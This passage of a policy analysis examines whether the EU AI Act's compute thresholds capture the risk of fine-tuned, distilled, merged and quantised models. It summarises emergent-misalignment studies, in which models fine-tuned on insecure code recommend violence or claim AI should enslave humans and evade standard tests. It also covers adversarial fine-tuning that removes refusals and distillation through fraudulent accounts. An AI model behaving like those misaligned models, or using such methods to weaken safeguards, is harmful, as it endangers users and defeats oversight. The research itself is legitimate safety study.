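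The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how providers can meet their Article 55 duties, is the obvious place for more precise instructions. Its third draft addressed the related question of when a company could rely on a base model's assessment instead of repeating it for a derivative. According to *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, signatories to the Code could do this for a "safely derived model". The base model's provider had to have completed the Code's risk process and resolved any known safety flaws. The signatory also had to have enough information about the base model, which the draft assumed if that model was open-source.

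The derivative also had to be no riskier than its base. It could not score more than negligibly higher on leading tests of general ability. The modification could not be intended to increase general capabilities, and the company could not have had reason to expect that it would do so or weaken safeguards. The company also must not foresee any new way the derivative could cause systemic harm. The lobbyists wanted to relax the condition on test scores so that the derivative only had to match its base in most categories of ability. That would be bad for safety, because a model could become much better at software engineering, which would increase the danger of cyberattacks, and still pass on the other categories.

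The draft measure applied to signatories that make derivatives, so it didn't specify which third-party modifications original developers should anticipate. But it rested on the assumption that an assessment of the base model remains valid for derivatives that are no more capable and have safeguards at least as strong. The Rotterdam assistant might not meet that description, because the firm trained it to know more about security flaws.

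An original developer could make its foresight more useful by publishing the range of modifications it has tested. Williams and colleagues similarly propose that a modifier might meet its duties by staying within the original developer's safety case, the documented argument that a model is safe enough to release. If the developer had tested fine-tuning on up to ten billion tokens of security reports, the Rotterdam firm could see that its one billion tokens were within the range. A company that trained the same model on four trillion tokens would be far outside it, although still below the Commission's one-third threshold.

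## Whether the share of compute tracks the change in danger

The Commission's one-third test makes sense only if a modification that uses little compute usually has little effect on how dangerous a model is. An original developer relies on much the same assumption when it publishes the range of fine-tuning it has tested. The relevant experiments support different conclusions, partly because they measure different things.

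### Three ways a model can become more dangerous

A modifier can add a capability that the base model lacked. If the Rotterdam firm trained its assistant on confidential reports about one bank's software, the assistant might exploit flaws that the base model's training data did not cover and that no prompt could have led the base model to find.

A modifier can also expose a capability that was already there. The base model may be able to find a flaw but refuse to try, or stop after one attempt, and a little training can make it try and keep trying. Testers call the search for such hidden capabilities elicitation, and it may require them to fine-tune the model themselves.

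Finally, a modifier can change how a model tends to behave, which researchers call its propensities, without changing what it can do. For example, a model that can identify which medicines are dangerous together could use that ability to warn a patient or to harm one.

Article 51(2) presumes high-impact capabilities, so it clearly covers a capability that a modifier adds. A capability that the modifier only exposes is harder to classify, because the Act's definition doesn't mention abilities that appear only after further training. If such an ability belongs to the base model, the presumption covered it from the start and the original developer should have looked for it; otherwise, the modifier created it. California's April 2024 draft treated such abilities as belonging to the base model.

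The presumption doesn't cover changes in a model's propensities. Such changes can still affect whether a modifier becomes a provider, because the Commission's standard of significant change covers systemic risk as well as capabilities. As Pacchiardi and colleagues point out, a model's propensities, and hence its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same. The one-third test therefore has to serve as a proxy for changes in propensities as well as in capabilities.

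### A large gain for about 5% of the compute

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built its R1 model by further training an earlier model, V3, mainly with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. At each training step, a preliminary version called R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions and was rewarded for the correct ones. DeepSeek's paper in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, reports 10,400 steps, which comes to about 5.3 million answers.

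According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3 took 2,788,000 H800 GPU-hours. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating training examples and 41,000 for R1 itself, a total of 147,000.

147,000 / 2,788,000 ≈ 5.3%

Without R1-Zero, the share is 1.6%. To reach one third, DeepSeek would have needed about 929,000 chip-hours, more than six times what it used. Chip-hours are only a rough guide to FLOP, because chips usually do fewer operations per hour when a model generates answers than when it trains on finished text. R1's share measured in FLOP is therefore probably lower than 5.3%.

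DeepSeek tested both models on the same tasks, with these results:

| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition (%) | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond, advanced science questions (%) | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software (%) | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions about format (%) | 86.1 | 83.3 |

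DeepSeek attributes the small gain in software repair to having done little reinforcement learning on such tasks. So the choice of training tasks mattered as well as the amount of compute.

These results matter legally because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, scored 79.2% on the mathematics test, so about 5% more compute raised DeepSeek's score from half of o1's to level with it. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters on each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives training compute of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If another company had downloaded V3 and done the same work, total compute would have stayed below 10^25 FLOP, and the company would not have become a provider under the one-third test.

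DeepSeek says the training mostly exposed abilities V3 already had. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*, concludes that pre-trained models have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, which hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute can bring out. If so, an original developer could find the ability by doing a similar training run itself. But a developer that had assessed V3 with ordinary questions in December 2024 would have badly underestimated what someone could turn it into a month later.

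The tests measure mathematics and programming, and a model can be good at both without being dangerous. But the *Nature* paper warns that better reasoning makes harmful plans more workable if someone gets past a model's safeguards. Light fine-tuning can also weaken those safeguards.

### A few thousand examples of bad code

Far smaller amounts of training can change a model's tendencies. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example by recommending violence or claiming that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of these questions, it did so 20% of the time, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. The rate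 for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%. Hacker and Holweg cite this effect, called emergent misalignment, as an argument against compute thresholds.

If each example had 500 tokens, the 6,000 examples would total 3 million tokens. For a model originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is one five-millionth as many.

The control experiments are stronger evidence against the one-third test than the headline rates are. Betley and colleagues trained other copies of the model in a very similar way, some on secure code and some on the same insecure code but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. Neither group became misaligned in the way the original copies did. Since these runs must have used roughly the same compute, compute can't explain the difference. The researchers suspect that the model responded to the intent the examples implied.

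In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on number sequences written by a model that had been told to be evil. The training data left out that instruction but contained many numbers with bad associations, such as 666. These models also became misaligned, especially when questions were formatted like the training examples. Someone doing the risk scan that Hacker and Holweg propose could easily overlook such data.

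Later studies reproduce the effect but differ on how common it is. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on insecure code made all four tested models less aligned (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large open Qwen models). In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained each of 12 open models twice on insecure code and twice on secure code. They found a consistent effect in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned in one of the two runs. Schreiber and Goldstein note that GPT-4o's misalignment rate in the original study was 20% on eight questions chosen afterwards, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

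The subject of the fine-tuning data may matter as much as the model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

The studies also disagree about whether careful training prevents misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have prevented the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues had concluded from a 32-billion-parameter model that simple measures such as early stopping were unlikely to work.

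*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that minor properties of the data can change the result. A difference in length between the good and bad answers largely explained why a few good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model almost at once. When the researchers evened out the lengths, models could again become misaligned repeatedly. Work reviewed in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that measured rates of misalignment also change when researchers re-score the same answers with a different judge or cut-off. Standard tests can miss misalignment too. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found models that passed them but still misbehaved in contexts resembling their training data.

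All this makes an ordinary small fine-tune less likely to turn a model malicious, but compute is still a poor measure of the change in danger. If the subject of the examples or the length of the answers can decide the outcome, a regulator learns little about a model's tendencies from the number of operations used to fine-tune it.

Emergent misalignment is also poor evidence that a modifier has created a high-impact capability. The affected models usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, and nothing suggests that they had learned to do anything dangerous beyond writing insecure code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict a model's alignment scores after fine-tuning from its internal activity beforehand, which suggests that the training draws on something already present. The experiments do show that a tiny modification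 may make the original developer's assessment of how its model behaves unreliable. That matters most for a very capable model that acts with little supervision.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

OpenAI obtained much less alarming results when it tried to raise the dangerous capabilities of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could not train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods to make one version as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. They compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open models including DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and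 Qwen3 Thinking.

The training substantially raised scores on many biology tests, partly because the model stopped refusing questions and partly because it became more capable. The modified model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

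After the cybersecurity training, the model's score on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach "High" capability in either field. OpenAI uses that label for capabilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

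The starting point probably explains much of the contrast with R1. DeepSeek had spent only 5,000 chip-hours on V3's post-training, so much of the model's reasoning ability had yet to be drawn out. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning, and Wallace and colleagues did not expect dramatic changes from more of it. The same share of compute can have very different effects, depending on how much of the model's ability the original developer has already drawn out.

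The study has several weaknesses as support for the Commission. OpenAI was testing a model it wanted to release. Its training sets were fairly small and its tools simple, and the team acknowledges that further pre-training on the biology texts it had filtered out might have added more capability. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. The result is also more than a year old and mainly shows how one model compared with others. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of open releases could raise the danger even if no single release made a clear difference.

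It is also unclear how the study relates to the one-third line, because an attacker with a seven-figure budget could be on either side of it. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) puts the training of gpt-oss at 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. One third of that is 700,000 hours, or $1.75 million at $2.50 an hour. The modest cybersecurity result is reassuring about ordinary fine-tuning, which uses far less compute, but it also suggests that a modifier could use enough compute to become a provider without making a model much better at hacking.

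### Changes that narrow a model

Some modifications make a model less useful for general work. When Betley and colleagues took a pre-trained Qwen model that had no other post-training and fine-tuned it on their programming examples, it answered every question with code. The researchers could still draw out its other knowledge by placing their questions inside a programming task. Heavier retraining can improve most skills and weaken one. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) found that their model improved on most tests but scored lower in coding.

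Pacchiardi and colleagues stress that adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them, but the share of compute used does not show which of the two a modification did. A company that used 40% of a systemic-risk model's compute to turn it into a narrow translation tool would cross the Commission's threshold and inherit the presumption. It would then have to rebut that presumption, even if the tool had lost most of the capabilities that justified it.

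### How much compute now goes into reinforcement learning

The number of modifiers that exceed the threshold will depend partly on how much compute later training uses relative to pre-training. Post-training took less than 0.2% of V3's chip-hours, but reinforcement learning now takes much more. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that it used about 1.4 million chip-hours in one full development pipeline, or 17% of the total, excluding data that the team generated separately. The paper predicts that this share will grow because models are writing longer chains of reasoning and using tools more, both of which require more text in training.

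In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share of a fixed compute budget for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. These models are much smaller than V3 or gpt-oss, so the trend may not continue at that size.

These figures are shares of total compute, whereas the Commission compares a modification with the base model alone. If reinforcement learning takes a share s of the total, it uses s / (1 − s) times as much compute as everything else. A modification that uses one third of the base model's compute therefore accounts for 25% of the combined total.

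| Case | Share of combined total | Relative to the rest of the training |
|---|---|---|
| R1, including R1-Zero | 5% | 5% |
| *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* | 17% | 20% |
| Best share, 50 million parameters | 20% | 25% |
| The Commission's line | 25% | 33% |
| Best share, 680 million parameters | 28% | 39% |

A modifier that used as much compute for reinforcement learning as these developers would come close to the threshold, and might cross it. But original developers do most of this training on their own models, which raises the threshold for everyone else. Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and another 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The base model's total is then 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a modifier may use up to 4 × 10^24 instead of 3.3 × 10^24. The modifier may also gain less from further training, because the developer has already brought out more of the model's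 abilities.

Continued pre-training can also exceed the one-third threshold. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 7.5 trillion tokens of continued pre-training for MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, along with about 258,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning that cost $530,000. An outside company that trained an existing model on 7.5 trillion more tokens would exceed one third of the original training compute if that model had been trained on fewer than 22.5 trillion tokens.

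One third of the compute used to train a base model at exactly 10^25 FLOP is about as much as all of DeepSeek-V3's training used. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the cost of renting chips for that training at $5.6 million. Many large companies could afford that, so it seems reasonable for the Commission to expect more modifiers to meet its criterion.

### Measuring the change directly

A regulator could avoid relying on compute by testing how far the modified model's behaviour differs from the base model's. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare two ways to do this in their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

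In one, testers score both models in four broad cognitive domains to produce a capability profile for each. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend adding up the absolute differences between the scores:

d = |A₁ − B₁| + |A₂ − B₂| + |A₃ − B₃| + |A₄ − B₄|

Here A is the base model's score and B is the modified model's score in each domain. If one company raises a model's score in one domain by 1 and a second company raises its score in another by 2, the distances are 1 and 2, and the final model is 3 away from the original. The distances add up as long as later changes don't reverse earlier ones. A regulator could use this to handle models modified by several companies in turn, for which the Commission has no rule.

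The other method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, corrects for expected agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so they would agree on about 65.3% of the questions. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is about 0.71, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than independent models would show. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

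The two methods can give different results. A modified model might get as many questions right as its base at every level of difficulty, but not the same questions. Its profile would then be unchanged, even though its answers were quite different.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles because the Act defines general-purpose models by their wide range of tasks. Profiles are a sensible way to decide whether a model is new, but are less suited to deciding whether it is more dangerous. They say a model that improved at only a few specific tasks would not count as new under this method. The Rotterdam assistant could become much better at attacking banks and barely change in any of the four domains. Comparing answers on a set of security questions would be more likely to reveal the change. Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest adding propensities to the profile, which would help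 with emergent misalignment, but they leave that for later work.

### Testing whether compute is a good proxy

Direct testing is fairly burdensome, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider cheaper proxies: the money or compute a modifier spent, the amount and variety of its data, and the strength of the alteration, such as how many parameters it changed. They do not assume that any of these predicts a change in behaviour. Some fine-tuning methods achieve a similar change at much lower cost than others, and their table treats compute as inapplicable to quantisation. They propose a protocol for testing the proxies separately for each common method of modification:

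1. Choose the measures that describe the modification, such as compute or the amount of data.
2. Design experiments that vary these measures systematically.
3. Apply the experiments to a set of models.
4. Measure the difference between each model's capability profile before and after.
5. If the measures predict that difference well enough, convert the chosen limit on behavioural change into a limit on the proxy.

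For quantisation, for example, researchers could store several models with 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and see how far each profile moves.

The Joint Research Centre said in October 2025 that its experts' work had informed the Commission's guidelines. But Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold, which they regard as a policy choice, so the one-third figure does not come from their study. They also give a reason to doubt that original developers can foresee small changes. A developer could in principle calculate the most that a given amount of fine-tuning would change its model, but the researchers know of no way to do this and are sceptical that one will appear soon.

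### What result would settle the question

Researchers could use the protocol to test the one-third line by replacing the four broad domains with dangerous capabilities. They would need several large open models, some trained with little reinforcement learning and some with a lot. They would modify each one by different methods and with different kinds of data, using perhaps 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 33% and 50% of its original compute. They would also have to try seriously to elicit the base model's abilities before comparing, since otherwise they could mistake an ability it already had for one the modification added.

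The evidence would support the Commission's one-third threshold if modifications using less than a third of the original training compute rarely gave a model dangerous abilities that its original developer's assessment had missed, while larger modifications often did. The threshold would also have to separate modifications that add such abilities from those that don't more accurately than other thresholds would, because a general tendency for larger modifications to have larger effects would support a threshold of 5% or 60% equally well.

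If modifications using a few percent of the original compute regularly produced dangerous abilities that the developer had missed, the line would be far too high. R1 is roughly this kind of result in mathematics and programming, but OpenAI's cybersecurity training is evidence against this pattern. If the data and the method predicted the gains much better than compute did, no line based on compute alone would work well. That is already the case for tendencies, where training runs of about the same size had opposite effects.

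Another possibility is that small modifications often expose dangerous abilities a model already has but almost never add new ones. A high threshold for modifiers could then be right, but only if original developers had to fine-tune their own models to look for those abilities before release.

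## Distilled and merged models

A fine-tuner changes a copy of someone else's weights, so a regulator can compare the compute used before and after the change. That comparison works poorly for distillation and merging, because a distiller does not change the teacher's weights and a merger uses almost no computation. In both cases, whether the presumption applies depends mainly on which past computation the law attributes to the new model. The Commission's rules on this are in Annex A.1 of its guidelines.

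### What Annex A.1 counts

Anyone who wants to know whether a derivative exceeds 10^25 FLOP must use the cumulative count. The European Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Recital 111 of the Act names pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training examples that a model writes). The annex then deals with particular items:

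| Computation | Counts towards the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Training behind weights that the developer merges, averages or uses as a starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning | No |
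| Safety tests and other purely diagnostic work | No |
| Failed experiments that only taught the developer's staff something | No |

The compute for discarded samples counts because the developer needed them to find the good ones. A developer that generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten must include the compute for all 100. Public synthetic data is exempt because a developer may not be able to tell it apart from other public text. The annex gives no reason for leaving out the compute used to train the teacher.

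Under these rules, a company that starts from another model's weights adds all the compute used to train them to its own model's total. If it instead trains on the other model's answers, it adds only the compute used to generate them, or nothing if the answers are public.

### A small student of a large teacher

Take the Rotterdam firm's base model as the teacher, with 400 billion parameters and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training. Another company has pre-trained its own model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. It runs the teacher privately to write 5 billion tokens of worked solutions, keeps the best billion and trains its small model on them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the additional compute is

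generation: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^9) = 4 × 10^21 FLOP

training: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^9 = 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP

Generating the solutions takes over 80 times as much compute as training on them, but the student's total is only about 7.24 × 10^23 FLOP, a fourteenth of the threshold. The teacher would have to generate about 11.6 trillion tokens for the student's total to pass 10^25 FLOP. If the annex included the teacher's training, the student would be far above the threshold from the start.

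The company has not modified the teacher, so the one-third test doesn't apply to the teacher's compute. The company developed the student itself, so it is the student's provider. Because the student exceeds 10^23 FLOP, the company would normally have the ordinary duties, but the 10^25 presumption does not apply.

If the company had instead started from someone else's open model of the same size, it would normally have no provider duties, even though the teacher model was a systemic-risk model. It would be a modifier of the small model, and its 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP of training would be about 1/5,000 of the one-third threshold.

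A student model can still be a systemic-risk model if it matches the most advanced models, and the European Commission can designate it as one. But the Commission recognises only two triggers for the duty to notify: crossing 10^25 FLOP, and modifying a model with high-impact capabilities above the one-third threshold. A distiller that meets neither has no duty to notify, so the Commission would have to find the student and establish its capabilities without a presumption.

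If the teacher is a closed model accessed through an API, the company may not know the model's parameter count, in which case it can't calculate the generation compute to within 30%. The annex doesn't mention distillation on existing text, where the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each next token. The general rule suggests that the teacher's computation counts there too, since it contributes to what the student can do.

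Lawyers disagree about whether the teacher model's training is exempt. Technology's Legal Edge, the DLA Piper blog, says the guidelines require developers of distilled or quantised variants to count the compute used to create the original model. For distillation, this is hard to reconcile with the annex, which expressly exempts the training of parent models.

The blog's reading makes more sense for a developer that distils its own model. The European Commission lists distillation, quantisation and merging among the techniques a provider may use within a single model's lifecycle. The original developer's small version may therefore fall under the large model's safety duties, while a rival's equally capable student model does not. This is uncertain, because the small version may have had its own large pre-training run, and the annex exempts the parent's training even where the parent and the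 model in question are the same.

### Merging two models below the threshold

Suppose two developers each release a model with 70 billion parameters, trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Neither model triggers the presumption. A third company averages their weights, which takes one addition and one division per parameter, or about 1.4 × 10^11 operations. A laptop could do this in minutes. But the annex includes the compute behind both sets of weights, so the merged model's total is

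6 × 10^24 + 6 × 10^24 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the Act's threshold, so the presumption would apply directly if the company were the provider. It is unclear whether the company is a provider, and the guidelines support at least three answers.

If the company has modified one of the models, and only its own averaging counts as the modification, the compute it used is far below the one-third threshold of 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The merged model then has enough compute for the presumption but no provider to notify the Commission. The wording gives this answer some support because, for an ordinary model, training compute means operations that directly update that model's parameters, and the second model's training never updated the first.

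The second model's training could instead count as part of the modification, since the company added that model's weights. The modification would then use as much compute as the original model, which is three times the threshold, so the company would be a provider with the full safety duties.

The company may also have developed a new model rather than modified an old one. The one-third test refers to "the original model", and a merge of two models in equal parts has no obvious original. Hacker and Holweg's criteria don't settle whether such a merge is a new model, because an average of two similar models may show no major changes in architecture, no very different behaviour and no training from scratch by another company.

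The figure of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is open to dispute if the two models share an ancestor. Most merges combine related models, because networks trained separately can encode the same skill differently in their weights, and a simple average then tends to destroy it. Suppose both models were fine-tuned from one base that took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and each fine-tune added 2 × 10^23. The total is 6.2 × 10^24 if the base's training is counted once and 1.2 × 10^25 if it is counted for each model. The lower total is the better reading because it matches the computation actually performed, but the annex does not mention shared ancestry.

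### What merging does to capability and safety

Even when two merged models have no common ancestor, their combined training compute probably overstates what the merged model can do. Both developers will have used most of their compute to teach their models much the same things from similar text, and averaging the weights is not equivalent to a single training run of twice the length.

A merged model can have a skill that its source models largely lacked. In *Evolutionary optimization of model merging recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2025) combined a Japanese language model with two English mathematics models, each with about 7 billion parameters. They used an automated search to decide how much of each model to include in each part of the network. The merged model solved 52% of a set of school mathematics problems in Japanese, while the three source models solved 9.6%, 18.4% and 30%.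 The source models scored lower because the Japanese model lacked the mathematical skill and the other two had poor Japanese.

Someone could combine dangerous skills by merging models, for example one that is strong on industrial control systems and one that is good at finding software flaws. Each source model's developer might have tested it properly and found nothing alarming. FLOP counts would be a poor guide to how dangerous the result is, since merging two small models with complementary skills could add more danger than merging two large ones with the same skills.

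Merging can also spread bad behaviour. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) found that common merging methods pass on a source model's poor safety training along with its expertise. Taking safety into account when choosing how to combine the weights reduced the problem. So a company that merges a careful developer's model with an anonymous one from the internet can't assume the result will refuse what the first model refused.

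### A quantised copy

A company stores the Rotterdam firm's base model in 4 bits per weight instead of 16, which shrinks it from about 800 gigabytes to 200. Some methods first run sample text through the model to choose the best rounding. With a million tokens of text, that takes

2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^6 = 8 × 10^17 FLOP

or about one fifteen-millionth of the one-third threshold. The company has altered nearly every weight, so it has probably modified the model, but the change makes the model slightly less accurate and is unlikely to be significant. It does not normally become a provider.

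The copy is still the product of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP because it contains the original weights in rounded form. If the company became the provider for some other reason, the presumption would apply at once. Under Hacker and Holweg's rule on branding, the company would become the provider if it put its own name on the copy. The claim in Technology's Legal Edge that the original compute counts is stronger in this case.

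The European Commission treats all operations equally, so training in low precision, such as 8-bit arithmetic, does not reduce the count either. The main danger of a quantised copy is that many more people can afford to run it, which neither the one-third test nor the 10^25 threshold measures.

| | Student of a large teacher | Merge of two models | Quantised copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the maker a modifier? | Not of the teacher | Unsettled | Probably |
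| Is the one-third test met? | Not applicable to the teacher | Only if the second model's training counts as part of the modification | No |
| Cumulative compute (FLOP) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^25, or about half that with a shared ancestor | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Could the 10^25 presumption apply directly? | No | Yes, if the maker is a provider | Yes, if the maker is a provider, which is unlikely |

A quantised copy or a merged model can have enough compute attributed to it to trigger the presumption of dangerous capability, even though its maker did almost no work. A student model trained by distillation can acquire much of a leading model's ability with less than a tenth of the compute needed to trigger the presumption.

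### Presuming that a student resembles its teacher

Hacker and Holweg would reverse the result for student models. They defend compute thresholds as a crude but usable proxy, but accept that distillation and reinforcement learning may soon make high thresholds obsolete. They would therefore treat a model distilled from one above the threshold, or otherwise produced to mimic one, as having the same generality and capabilities as that model, "barring evidence to the contrary".

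One argument is that the compute threshold matters only as a sign of capability. A small model normally falls below it because nobody has used enough compute to make the model highly capable. But a low compute figure is poor evidence that a distilled model is weak, because the student acquires, with little compute, part of the capability that the teacher's developer used much more compute to produce.

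They also regard a distilled model as a new model, especially when a different company makes it, even if it behaves almost exactly like its teacher. Its maker is therefore a full provider and can't use Recital 109 to limit its duties to a modification. They think the Act's rule on cooperation between successive providers doesn't apply to new models either, so the teacher's developer wouldn't have to help the maker with its evidence. That may not matter much for rebutting the presumption, because the maker can test the student model itself.

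The proposal has a weak basis in current law. Article 51(2) bases its presumption on compute alone, and the Commission's two triggers for notification don't mention distillation. Hacker and Holweg point to the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold, but the Commission would have to justify the designation. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators to Article 51 through delegated acts, which seems the more natural way to introduce a presumption about student models.

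### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature wrote a version of this rule and then removed it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a "frontier model" as one that its developer had trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one that someone had made by applying knowledge distillation to such a model at a compute cost above $5 million.

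The bill defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Because similar capability was part of the definition, the state would presumably have had to show it before the duties applied. Hacker and Holweg would instead assume that the smaller model is capable and let its maker prove otherwise.

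The clause was also easy to avoid. It didn't cover a student as large as its teacher. It also didn't cover a student of a student, because the teacher had to be a frontier model of the first kind. It probably didn't cover a model trained by reinforcement learning on a teacher's scores. The $5 million referred to the final training run, which seems to exclude the cost of having the teacher write the examples.

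The bill placed its duties on "large developers", defined as those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. Any developer that had trained a frontier model from scratch qualified, because one such model cost more than that. A company that only made distilled models, at $6 million each, would have needed 17 of them to qualify. The clause would therefore mainly have extended the largest developers' duties to their own smaller models, while a start-up with one very capable distilled model would have been exempt.

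The law firm Burgher Gray (2026) criticised the clause under the heading "The knowledge distillation trap" and noted that New York's attorney general could not practically enforce the act against a Chinese developer with no US presence. That weakens any state rule on distillation, since the best-known complaints concern foreign companies.

Cooley explains that the governor signed the original act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the whole article and substituted a definition based only on 10^26 operations, with no cost test or distillation clause. The New York State Legislature lists only the amended version as taking effect in 2027.

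Like California's, the new definition adds the compute a developer uses to modify a model to the compute of the original training run. A student model trained from scratch on another model's answers is not a modification of that model in any ordinary sense. If its own training took 10^24 operations, it would be far below the threshold, however closely it matched its teacher. If the developer instead started from a frontier model's weights, the original run would count, at least towards the model's status. New York therefore draws much the same distinction between weights and outputs as the Commission.

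### How much capability a student acquires

The case for presuming that student models are capable depends on how much they learn from their teachers. DeepSeek published an unusually clear comparison of teacher and students with its R1 model in January 2025. It fine-tuned several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems with solutions written by R1, and then ran the same tests on R1 and the smaller models.

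| Model | AIME 2024, school mathematics (%) | GPQA Diamond, advanced science (%) | Codeforces, programming (rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 2,029 |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 62.1 | 1,691 |
| Student with 7 billion parameters | 55.5 | 49.1 | 1,189 |
| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 954 |

The largest of these students reached 91% of the teacher's mathematics score and 87% of its science score, while the smallest reached 36% and 47%. A presumption that every student matches its teacher would be nearly right for some students and clearly wrong for others, though the maker of the smallest could rebut it with an afternoon of tests.

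DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model with large-scale reinforcement learning, without R1's answers. That version scored 47% in mathematics and 55% in science. Training on R1's answers was therefore much more effective than applying reinforcement learning to the small model, which supports Hacker and Holweg's point that the student model benefits from work the teacher's developer has already done.

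If each example averaged 5,000 tokens, training the 32-billion-parameter student on all of them once would take about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. Another company that did the same would use several orders of magnitude less compute than one third of its base model's training compute. However, the comparison covers mathematics, science and programming, and doesn't directly measure dangerous capabilities. Skills that need broad factual knowledge may also transfer less well to a small model.

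A student may acquire tendencies as well as skills, as the models that Betley and colleagues trained on an "evil" model's number sequences did.

### What developers report about their rivals

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using its Claude models to improve their own. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI similarly told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

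Sixteen million exchanges is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used for R1's students, so the scale is large enough to matter. Yet it would hardly register under Annex A.1. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens and the teacher had 400 billion parameters, generating them all would take about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, around a quarter of one percent of the Act's threshold. (Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, so the true figure could be well above or below this.)

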